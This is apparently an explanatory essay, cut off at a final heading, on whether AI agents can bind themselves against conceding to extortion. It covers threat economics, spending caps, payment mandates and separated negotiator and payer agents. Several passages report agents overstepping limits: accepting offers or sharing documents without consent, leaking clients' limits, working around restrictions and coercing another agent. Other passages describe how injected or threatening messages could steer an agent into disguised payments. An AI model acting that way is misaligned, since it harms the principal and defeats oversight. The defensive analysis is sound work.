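# Whether AI agents can and should bind themselves against conceding to threats

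## Threats, concessions and what it means to be bound

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that acts for a person or organisation, its principal. Firms let such agents pay invoices, move data and negotiate with suppliers. An agent with those powers can make concessions, so someone may try to extract them with threats. An old piece of advice from bargaining theory is to make yourself unable or unwilling to give in, and to let everyone know, because a threatener who expects to gain nothing has less reason to start. Whether AI agents can or should follow this advice is much less settled.

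Suppose an agent manages the accounts of a mail-order firm. It receives a message demanding 10 thousand dollars (the demand, D) and threatening to knock the firm's website offline in the busiest week of the year if the firm doesn't pay. The outage would cost the firm 100 thousand (the harm, H). The sender has already spent 1 thousand picking out the firm and making contact (the cost of making the threat, m), and would have to spend another 4 thousand renting machines for the attack (the cost of carrying it out, K). On these figures the agent should pay, since D is less than H. But if the agent reasons this way, the firm is worth threatening again next month, and so is every other firm that runs the same agent.

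### What counts as a threat

A threat is a declared intention to harm a target unless the target meets a demand, where carrying out the harm would require the threatener to give up something it would otherwise keep. The target is the agent or its principal. A concession is anything the target gives up to avert the harm, whether money, data, access, silence or some action.

The part about cost goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) described a threatener as someone who says he will do what he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) keep this idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, where the threatened act would harm the principal and the threatener would otherwise have no interest in it.

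Schelling distinguished threats from warnings by whether carrying them out would leave the speaker worse off. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not. A mortgage lender's letter ("pay, or we repossess") is also a warning. Once the borrower stops paying, repossession gets the lender a house it can sell, so it will repossess whatever the borrower's attitude to threats. An agent that answered the letter with a policy of never giving in would lose the house without deterring anyone.

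A flood forecast can involve the same numbers as the extortion message if moving the stock costs 10 and leaving it in place loses 100. But a flood isn't an attempt to get the 10 from the agent, so the agent should move the stock, because refusing to would not make floods any rarer.

Bargaining offers are harder to distinguish from threats, because the cost test alone does not rule them out. A supplier that says "12 or no deal" also loses by walking away, since it gives up its profit on the sale. The difference is that if the supplier walks away, the firm is no worse off than if the two had never met, whereas the outage does leave it worse off than that. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure, and distinguishes them by a "default option", roughly what each side would have done if it were pursuing its own interests.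 This notion is vague, as the essay acknowledges. If a supplier of ten years' standing says it will stop deliveries unless the price goes up, the default could be either continued supply or no supply.

The cost test also classifies as threats some demands that an agent ought to meet. A city that goes to court over a 50-dollar parking fine spends more than 50 dollars, and Schelling counted society's threats to prosecute crimes among threats in general. The extortion essay suggests that people accept these threats because the average person gains from a practice of punishing harmful acts and loses from a practice of extortion. A refusal policy, meaning a rule against conceding to threats, therefore needs an exception for institutions such as courts and tax offices, but this exception gives extortionists a reason to pose as one of them.

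A threatener may bind itself before it speaks, for instance by setting the attack to start automatically unless the money arrives. Schelling noted that its message is then in effect a warning, since it is a true statement of what will happen. To tell threats from warnings, we therefore have to ask whether carrying out the attack would have been against the threatener's interests before it bound itself. Otherwise any extortionist who committed in advance would count as merely giving a warning, as a mortgage lender does.

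### When a threat pays

The game has three moves. The threatener decides whether to threaten, and spends m if it does. The target then concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it.

Once the agent has refused, the threatener can no longer get the 10, and attacking would still leave it 4 worse off. A threatener that considered only what follows the refusal would therefore back down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated this as the distinguishing feature of a threat, which the threatener has no incentive to carry out "either before the event or after". If a target were sure that the threatener would back down, it would refuse, and nobody would bother to threaten it. The threatener therefore needs a reason or mechanism to follow through, such as a reputation among other victims or a script that runs automatically.

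The agent can seldom rule out an attack after a refusal. Let q be its estimate of the chance of such an attack. The agent loses qH on average if it refuses and D if it pays, so it does better to pay whenever q is above D/H, which here is 0.1. A target that decides only after the threat has arrived will therefore pay, because the sender has already spent m and no choice the target makes now can undo the threat.

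Future threats complicate this. The extortion essay notes that conceding may cost far more than the sum demanded if it encourages others to try. Suppose a firm expects one payment of 10 to attract ten more demands of the same size, and a refusal to attract none. It would lose 110 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it should refuse even if the attack is certain to follow. But an agent that handles each message as a separate task will not take later demands into account unless someone has designed it to.

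Now take the threatener's side, before it has spent anything. Let p be the chance that the target concedes, and suppose that the threatener will carry out the threat on refusal. It gains D with probability p, loses K with probability 1 − p, and pays m in any case. The threat is unprofitable when

pD < (1 − p)K + m, which is the same as p < (K + m)/(D + K).

With D = 10, K = 4 and m = 1, the limit is 5/14, or about 0.36. This requirement is surprisingly loose, since the sender loses on average even when threatening an agent that concedes one time in three.

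The condition is much stricter if the sender can bluff. A threatener that backs down after every refusal never incurs K, so the condition becomes pD < m, and p has to be below m/D, here 0.1. If the sender mails the same message to thousands of firms and m falls to ten dollars per firm, p has to be below 0.001. A threatener could also carry out just over one in ten refused threats, which is enough to make paying cheaper for the firm than refusing. It would then lose money only if p is below about 0.13. An anonymous sender can easily back down quietly, so agents should be designed to meet the lower limits.

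H, the size of the harm, does not appear in the condition. A larger harm makes paying more tempting for the target, but it does not change what the threatener earns from a given p. H matters when deterrence fails, because an agent that refuses and is then attacked costs its firm 100 instead of 10. Some threateners, such as those acting out of malice, do not weigh what they could gain against what they could lose.

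Besides refusing, a target can make threats unprofitable by raising K, the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat. In the extortion essay's example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost to herself of $500. If m is zero, her threat loses money on average when Bob pays less than a third of the time. Suppose Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she carries out her threat. K then rises to $2,500 and the limit on p to about 0.71, so threatening Bob would lose money on average even if he paid seven times out of ten. The button has no effect on a bluffer, because she never carries out her threat.

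Anyone with access to a language model can estimate p by sampling it repeatedly, whereas p for a human target is a guess. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios and sampled each model 20 times per scenario. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a directory listing. In early trials some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats (such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones, until the prompt told them not to. The experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are out of date, but models probably still come with a p that nobody chose. Twenty samples are also too few to show that a model never concedes, since one that concedes one time in ten has a 12% chance of showing no concession in twenty tries.

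### How losing an option can help

Binding is any arrangement made in advance that removes the option to concede or makes conceding much less likely. In the condition above, binding lowers p before the threatener spends m.

Schelling argued that giving up options can help an agent because the other side takes those options into account, even if the agent would ignore them. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. If he can show that he is unable to pay more, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.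 He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit applied the idea to a threat. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe, or he will shoot the man's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Even if the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them describing the getaway car. So the man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He reels about the room and invites the robber to kill the children he loves. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and he is unlikely to note the car's number plate, so the robber's best course is to run. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

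The drug works because the robber can see its effect and is still free to leave. Schelling was wary of relying on the threatener's freedom to back down. He wrote that the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener commits himself, since it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat that can no longer be withdrawn. If the robber had bound himself beforehand to shoot at any refusal, taking the drug would have got the children killed. An agent's binding likewise has to be in place, and known, before the extortionist picks a target.

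Parfit also described what happens when such a binding fails. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave visibly turns himself into someone who ignores all threats, and the slavery ends. Later, his former master forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it that day, a distinction he also defended in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001). Some decision theorists disagree and call the refusal rational. Either way, a binding that gave way whenever refusal looked disastrous would not have ended the slavery, because the master would have known it would give way.

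Threateners can bind themselves as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI agents can make credible commitments, which others have good reason to believe, they can also make credible threats. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the files. Schelling reasoned that when both sides can bind themselves, the advantage goes to whoever does so first and lets the other know. He imagined two people bargaining by letter who each send a final offer before the other's has arrived, so that both are stuck. In the mail-order case, when an unbending agent meets an unbending attacker, the firm loses 100 and the attacker loses 5.

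### Cannot, will not, or would pay for it

Schelling's examples contain three rather different ways to bind a bargainer, and each has a counterpart for AI agents.

A bargainer may be unable to concede. Schelling's buyer could be an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks, and banks put time locks on their vaults for much the same reason. Italy froze the assets of kidnap victims' families to limit their ability to pay. According to Vannini, Detotto and McCannon in *Ransom Kidnapping*, such limits make kidnapping rarer but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die and how long captors hold them. An AI agent could be bound similarly by a spending limit that the bank enforces, or by being allowed to negotiate without holding payment credentials. Someone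 else can still release the money, so the extortionist may go looking for that person.

A bargainer may be able to concede but not do so, like Parfit's man after the drug. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief might be the best protection, because it is more convincing than pretence. He added that if it fails to convince and the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. In the AI counterpart, the developer (the company that trains the model) trains it to refuse. The agent can still access the money, so the protection depends on how it behaves under pressure.

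A bargainer may also face a penalty for conceding. Schelling's buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Going even a dollar over the limit would then cost him more than the $20,000 the house is worth to him. A penalty that is too small doesn't change the bargainer's choice and only adds to his loss. In the mail-order case, if the attack is certain to follow a refusal, the penalty for paying must exceed 90 to make refusal cheaper. If the attack is only as likely as not, the penalty must exceed 40. A firm could set this up by locking a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs without anyone's further consent, which would destroy the deposit if the agent pays. A legal fine for paying ransoms works the same way.

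Schelling saw a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, so the bet only shifts the negotiation to the third party. If the program destroys a deposit instead, the seller has no third party to approach. An AI agent, however, has no money of its own to lose. The penalty falls on the principal, and it changes what the agent does only to the extent that training or instructions make the agent take the principal's losses into account.

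## Spending and authority limits set by the principal

Companies that let an AI agent spend money usually limit how much it can spend and whom it can pay. The simplest way is to write a budget into the agent's instructions, but a threatener may be able to persuade the agent to ignore them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) warns against giving an agent card details and a prompt to keep to a budget, because the limit then depends on how reliably the agent behaves. It suggests that the booking service store the card and enforce the limit instead. The agent then can't exceed the limit, whatever a threatener persuades it to try.

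Payment companies now sell such limits. In August 2026 the fintech company Mercury launched cards that give an agent its own payment credential instead of a human's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Some agent cards cover a single transaction and others a recurring budget. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) describes how the two companies control agents' purchases through tokens, which stand in for the card number. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) reports that many shoppers still want to approve each purchase themselves.

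An agent can also carry credentials that state its limits. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, which a user signs to state what a particular agent may do on their behalf. The token has an expiry date or can be revoked, and any service the agent approaches can check it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that an agent can pass on to another agent but cannot widen, so an agent with a $2,000 limit can't avoid it by giving the job to another agent.

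### A coerced payment under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In late July 2026, Lumar, a vendor that tracks such standards, still described AP2 as being in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by third parties, so AP2's safeguards have probably rarely been tested by real extortionists.

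The protocol uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. An open mandate sets the conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Suppose the mail-order firm wants its agent to restock packaging from either of two suppliers, for at most $2,000, while the manager is away. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase proceeds as follows.

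1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate (which goods, from which merchants) and an open payment mandate (which payees, how much, by when).
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it, shows the drafts to the manager. The manager approves them and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The manager leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier returns a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
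4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. They include a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, which ties them to it.
5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with every condition in the open one. It releases a payment token only if all of them hold.
6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks the goods against the conditions. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.

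Suppose the agent now receives an extortion message demanding $10,000 and decides to pay. It has no card number to send, because AP2 keeps card data away from shopping agents, so the threatener has to pose as a merchant and issue a signed checkout. The agent can write and sign closed mandates for this checkout, but the credential provider will reject them because the threatener is not on the list of payees and the amount is over the maximum. Either violation alone would make the provider return an error and release no token.

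These limits work even if the threatener has fully persuaded the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The checks run in ordinary code, and the agent's reasons for paying don't affect them.

But the firm has to choose the right conditions. The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* are all optional, and they include an amount range for each payment, a list of payees, a total budget, a payment frequency and a date range. A mandate with a high maximum and no list of payees would let the extortion payment through. The check on the goods is also weaker than the check on the payee, because the merchant does it. A listed supplier that turned to extortion could issue a checkout for ten boxes at $2,000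 and then approve it.

Expiry dates also help. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task needs. An example in the documentation lets an agent spend up to $200 at a single shop and expires after an hour. If a threat comes after that, the agent has no power to pay anyone. An agent that pays a monthly bill needs a much longer mandate and can make payments throughout that time.

A limit binds an agent only if it covers every route by which the agent could pay. The access-control survey describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. So if the finance and sales departments have both authorised an agent, finance cannot bind it alone. Agents may also find routes that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude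 models sometimes worked around restrictions.

### What a cap does to the demand

A list of approved payees prevents an agent from paying a stranger. A spending cap is a much weaker commitment, because the agent can still pay a stranger any amount up to the cap.

Suppose the agent gives in to every demand it can meet, and its principal has capped payments at C. A threatener that knows the cap will demand exactly C. Because the agent pays, the threatener never has to carry out the threat, and it gains C − m, where m is the cost of making the threat. The cap therefore deters threats only if it is below m. In the mail-order case, m is $1,000, so a cap of $10,000 gives the threatener a profit of $9,000, and even a cap of $2,000 gives it $1,000. To deter mass-mailed threats that cost $10 each, the cap would have to be under $10, which is too low for the agent to pay most invoices.

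A spending cap that is too high to deter a threat can still limit the loss. If the cap is 10 thousand, a threatener that would have asked for 40 thousand gets only 10 thousand. But one that would have asked for 5 thousand may learn from the cap that it can ask for 10 thousand.

Caps work better with an agent that sometimes refuses. C then replaces D in the condition for an unprofitable threat, which raises the limit that p, the chance that the agent concedes, must stay below. If the threatener carries out refused threats, a cap of 2 thousand raises this limit from about 0.36 to (4 + 1)/(2 + 4), or about 0.83. If the threatener only bluffs, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But p is likely to rise too, because smaller demands are more tempting to meet. To an agent that weighs only the present threat, paying looks cheaper than refusing once the chance of an attack exceeds 2%, compared with 10%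 without the cap.

A cap on each payment does not limit the total a threatener can demand, because they can ask for 10 thousand in five payments of 2 thousand. AP2's budget condition deals with this by adding up everything the agent has spent under the same mandate. Separate caps for each payee have a similar weakness, because each new payee raises the total the agent can spend. The payment provider Dakota, whose agent mandates give every payee its own budget, therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

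Many firms require a second approval above a certain amount. A threatener that knows the amount will treat it as another cap. If a manager has to approve anything over 1,500 dollars, the threatener will demand 1,500.

So far the threatener has known the cap. If it doesn't, the cap may leave the firm worse off. Suppose half of all agents have a cap of 2 thousand and half a cap of 10 thousand, all of them pay when they can, and the threatener can't tell them apart. A demand for 2 thousand always succeeds and brings in 1 thousand after 1 thousand in costs. A demand for 10 thousand succeeds half the time, and when it fails, the threatener spends another 4 thousand carrying out the threat. On average it brings in 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 thousand, so the threatener will demand 10 thousand. Firms with the low cap then suffer an outage costing 100 thousand because their agents can't pay. If the threatener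 had known about the low cap, these firms would have lost only 2 thousand. An agent with the low cap could reply that 2 thousand is all it can pay, but an agent with the high cap could send the same reply.

### Data, access and silence

A threatener that can't get money may ask for something else that a payment mandate doesn't cover. The agent in the mail-order firm might be able to export the customer list, reset a password, issue a refund, delete a log or approve a supplier's application. It might also agree not to report something it has seen.

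D is then the value to the threatener of the best concession the agent can still make. If the customer list would fetch 3 thousand dollars, the threatener gains 2 thousand after the cost of making the threat, even though the agent cannot pay any money. The firm may lose far more than 3 thousand dollars when its customers' addresses leak. A firm that blocks payments but lets the agent hand over customer data could therefore end up worse off than one that blocks neither, if threateners would otherwise have settled for a modest sum of money.

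South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources (which files, tools and services an agent can use) from limits on tasks (what it may do with them). They recommend building on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. If the agent has no access to the customer database, no threat can make it hand the database over. But an agent that answers customers' questions needs to read their records and send messages, and these permissions, though fairly harmless separately, together allow it to send the records to a threatener. The access-control survey describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. These might include reading many records and then writing to an outside address, but someone has to think of each combination beforehand.

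An agent can also concede to a threat through a permitted payment. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), an agent can stay within its card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, a supplier on the approved list could threaten to withhold deliveries in the busiest week unless the agent accepts a worse contract. If the agent agrees and the price is within its mandate, the payment goes through as usual.

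An agent's silence about a break-in is even harder to deal with, because access controls can only block actions. The firm would need a record of events that doesn't rely on the agent's reports.

### The threat moves to the principal

Spending and authority limits bind the agent, but the principal who set them can usually change them. Dakota, for example, lets a recognised signer raise the amounts in an existing mandate without a second signature. Under AP2, a merchant or credential provider that finds a condition unmet can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. This is useful when a price has gone up by a few dollars, but in an extortion case it gives the threatener a way to reach somebody who can pay.

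The p in the threatener's calculation is therefore the chance that either the agent or its principal concedes. If the agent cannot pay but passes every threat to a manager who approves three in ten of them, p is 0.3. With the figures in the mail-order case, that is low enough to make a threat unprofitable for a threatener that carries out its threats, but three times too high to deter a bluffer. The manager also faces the same choice the agent would have faced.

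Involving a person still helps. A manager who sees every demand may notice, for example, that three more threats followed the last payment, which the agent may not. The threatener may also have to spend time dealing with the manager. If this raises the cost of a mass-mailed threat from $10 to $200, a bluffer who demands $10,000 loses money on average whenever the chance of payment is below 2%, instead of only when it is below 0.1%.

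Requiring two managers to approve lowers p further. If each independently approved conceding to 30% of threats, both would approve only 9% of the time, just under the bluffer's limit of 10% in the original case. But the two would read the same message and fear the same outage, so they would tend to agree, and p would fall by less than this.

The threatener can also try to keep the manager from noticing the threat. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests grant them without checking them properly. A coerced agent could describe the payment as an urgent invoice. The threatener could also reach the agent before it has a mandate. Under AP2 the agent drafts its own mandates, so it could add the threatener's shell company to the list of suppliers, and the only remaining safeguard would be the manager's review of that list.

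A principal could make its own limits harder to lift, for instance by delaying every increase by a week, like the time lock on a bank vault. A two-day deadline would then pass before any increase took effect, though the threatener might still carry out the threat. Limits set by someone else may also be harder to lift. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that card networks are setting rules for what business payment agents may do. A frightened manager probably could not waive a network's rule on the spot, but could still pay by bank transfer.

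### Limits that nobody announces

These schemes were designed mainly to stop an agent from buying something its principal never wanted, either because it misunderstood the request or because an attacker misled it. AP2 therefore requires proof that the user approved the purchase. But a user facing extortion may well approve the payment. A manager who gives in and adds the threatener to the list of payees has signed a valid mandate, and AP2's records could later serve as evidence that the manager agreed to the payment.

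A spending cap works against fraud even if the fraudster doesn't know about it, because the credential provider rejects the payment. But the cap cannot deter a threatener that discovers it only when the payment fails.

AP2 hides the limits as far as it can to protect the user's privacy. The agent reveals only the conditions that a checker needs for the current purchase. The payment mandate, which contains the budget, goes to the credential provider and the payment companies, while the merchant receives the checkout mandate. The trusted surface may even add decoy entries so that nobody can count the hidden conditions. An outsider planning a threat would learn nothing about how much the agent can pay.

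A threatener doesn't need to know a particular firm's limits if it knows what limits are usual. If it picks firms at random, p is the share of firms that will pay. On the mail-order figures, threats stop being profitable once fewer than 36% of firms would pay a stranger $10,000, or fewer than 10% if the threatener is bluffing. Above those thresholds, a firm with strict limits still receives threats because enough other firms would pay. Once strict limits are common, they also protect a firm that has none, provided that threateners can't identify it.

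A firm that wants its limits to deter threats has to tell people about them, but some details would help threateners. They could use an announced cap of 2,000 dollars to decide how much to demand, or a published list of payees to choose whom to impersonate. It is probably safest to announce only that the agent can't pay anyone outside an approved list or release customer data to anyone.

South and colleagues do want agents to disclose their limits, but for another reason. In their example, a doctor's agent that can read only text logs in to a medical portal that treats it as able to watch a specialist's video too, and it makes a diagnosis without the video. If a token had disclosed this limit, the portal could have sent the case to a person for review. An agent could show the same kind of token to anyone who threatens it. The token would prove what the agent is currently allowed to do, but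 the threatener would know that the manager could later sign a new one with different limits.

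## Negotiators that have no power to pay

A principal can divide the work between two components instead of limiting what one agent may pay. The negotiator talks to outsiders but holds no money or passwords. The payer holds both and never reads messages from outside. A gate between them, written in ordinary code, passes on only what a fixed rule allows. In the mail-order firm, the negotiator would write to suppliers and customers, and the payer would hold the payment mandate.

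The design comes from work on prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The quarantined model might find an email address in a message and store it under a label. The privileged model can then order an email to that label without seeing the address, which ordinary software fills in when the email is sent. The aim is to stop untrusted text from ever triggering a harmful action.

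Threats are harder to keep out than injections. An injection works by getting a model to mistake text for orders, so an accurate report that a message contains such orders does little harm. But an accurate report of a threat works as well as the threat itself. If the payer learns that the website will go down unless the firm pays $10,000, it has the same reason to pay as the negotiator had. A gate against threats therefore has to withhold true and relevant information from the payer.

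### One threat under three escalation rules

Escalating means asking the payer to do something the negotiator can't. Suppose the negotiator may forward anything it likes. When an extortion message arrives, the negotiator can't pay, so it forwards the message with a note on how serious the attack looks. The payer then faces the same choice as an undivided agent, and the threatener has lost only a few minutes. The chance of a concession, p, is the chance that the negotiator forwards the demand times the chance that the payer then meets it. If these are 90% and 50%, p is 0.45, and even a threatener that carries out its threats makes a profit. The firm loses almost no legitimate business, because the payer hears about every price rise and overdue bill in full.

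Suppose the gate accepts only a form with fixed fields: payee, order number, amount, and a reason chosen from a short menu. No field has room for a threat. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for bug reports, which anyone can write. A disposable sub-agent with no access to project files or the network reads the report and returns one word from a menu, so a hostile report can change only which word comes back. With the payment form, the extortion message could reach the payer only as a request to send $10,000 to a stranger, without an order number, and the payer would reject it.

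The threatener's best move is then to make the negotiator disguise the payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also tells the agent to send Mallory £1,000, the extra payment violates Dongol's criterion, because no invoice could make an uncorrupted agent pay twice. If the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, the criterion is satisfied, because an uncorrupted agent would also pay whoever the invoice named. A coerced negotiator could likewise enter the threatener's account on the form for a delivery the firm is expecting. The payer can catch this only by checking the account against a record that the negotiator can't edit. Suppose the negotiator falsifies one form in five, and the payer catches three out of four false forms. Then p is 0.05, low enough to deter the bluffer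 in the mail-order case but not a mass mailer.

Data can also leak through the split. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a quarantined model that reads Alice's private notes together with an attacker's email. Without using any tools, the model copies the notes into the reply, which the rest of the system then sends. The firm's customer list therefore belongs on the payer's side of the gate.

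The form also keeps out messages that the payer should act on. A crude filter would treat both a mortgage lender's letter and a supplier's notice that it will stop deliveries until the firm settles an overdue bill as threats. The menu in *L3M* limits how far hostile text can steer the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies a problem with restricted summaries in long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its plans based on what it reads and the summary leaves some of that out. If the attack is real, somebody should be preparing for it, so the gate could send the original message to the firm's security staff, who can strengthen the website's defences but can't pay anyone.

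Under the strictest rule, the negotiator can't escalate at all. The payer pays only for orders the manager has already placed, and the negotiator just arranges deliveries and answers questions. It replies to the extortion message that it can't pay or pass the demand on, and nothing the threatener writes to it will produce money. The rule also hurts the firm's ordinary trade, because the negotiator can't accept a price $50 above the order, take on a cheaper supplier or grant a refund that nobody foresaw.

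A negotiator with no power to pay can still reveal information, which a threatener could use to find out who can pay and how much. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models bargain for a simulated client. Depending on the model, they told the other side their client's limit in between 2% and 80% of episodes. The scripted counterparty then offered exactly that limit, so the disclosure could lose the client everything it stood to gain. The agents also had to ask the client before accepting offers in a certain range. In 2–23% of episodes, they accepted such an offer without asking or shared a protected document without consent. Liu tried a check in code on one model, and it removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but none of the disclosures, because it didn't inspect messages. The leading models may do better, but such a check would miss disclosures by any model.

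Agents that can concede often do. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to coerce another over a meeting time. The coercing agent got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, while 44.7% ended with no meeting.

### When delegation binds the principal

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling with the idea that a player can commit itself by sending a delegate with irreversible instructions. To deter threats this way, the principal must give instructions that the threatener can see and nobody can secretly change, and must block every other way to get the money.

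Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders can't see can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes (those where no player would gain by changing only its own strategy) if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual incentive problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Roughly, secret instructions can't affect what the other side expects, so the principal might as well tell the agent to do what the principal would have done. Katz thought these conditions typically fail among people, and that terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent. An AI negotiator that earns no pay and serves only its principal probably wouldn't be committed in this way.

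A threatener that can't read an agent's instructions may also misjudge them from the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote one prompt that tells the model never to give in to empty or silly threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. Anyone who tried only empty threats on that agent would conclude that it never concedes.

Hidden instructions sometimes work if the other side can see that there is a delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if she refuses. A responder playing for herself would accept $1, so he offers $1. Now suppose she can hire a delegate under a contract that may reward refusing low offers. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. He may reason that nobody would pay a delegate to do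 what she would have done anyway, and so offer $5. Offering $5 makes sense for him only if he is at least 80% sure that the delegate would refuse $1. This reasoning is weak for AI agents, because firms use them to save labour and a threatener who meets one learns little about its instructions.

The principal must also be unable to change the instructions in private. Once a threat arrives, a firm that fears the outage and its negotiator would both rather drop the refusal. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that if the parties can renegotiate without friction, the contract has no strategic effect, because the other side foresees the change. In some games the commitment survives if the party that has to agree to the change can't see what the other side did. In their bargaining example, a third party turns down a new contract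 that it would have accepted had it known the other player's move.

A payer that sees only forms is in a similar position to the third party in the model. It can't tell whether a request for wider powers follows a threat or a good offer, so if it refuses them all, it also refuses the coerced ones. But the third party refuses because it expects to lose money by agreeing. A payer that works for the same firm as the negotiator doesn't have that incentive, so its refusal has to come from a fixed rule.

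Separating the negotiator from the payer fails if threats can reach the payer another way. A payer with access to the firm's shared mailbox will read the extortion message even if the form leaves it out. A threatener turned away by the negotiator can still try to reach the manager, just as it can when the agent has a spending limit.

### Whether one system has separable parts

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying "subagents that are bound to auditable instructions". A negotiator with a public refusal policy and no means of escalating would be a simple example, if outsiders could verify both.

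DiGiovanni also warns that two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either has verified what the other did. They would then be stuck, like Schelling's two letter-writers.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an earlier essay by one of the centre's researchers, casts doubt on whether a capable system can be divided so neatly. The author thinks it unlikely that the parts of an effective agent's reasoning could be separate enough to leave it no chance to cheat by misusing a part that looks trustworthy. A delegate that differs from its principal only in its goals is also no more transparent than the principal. Developers could train a delegate openly for one bargaining task, but something still has to carry out the bargain, and the author presumes that this would take a more generally competent agent.

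This doubt is weaker for two programs with separate credentials than for two modules of one mind. If only the payer has the card, the negotiator can't use it, however similar they are. But both may be the same model with different prompts, and they may be able to pass each other more information than the gate's designer intended. Three requests in an hour for exactly $10,000 would probably let a capable payer guess that the negotiator was being threatened, even with the reason marked "other".

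A payer made of ordinary code that only compares each form with the order book can't act on the hint. It also avoids what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the specification-execution gap, where a principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it at the time. The drawback is that code can't evaluate an unusual but honest request.

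### Who owns the refusal

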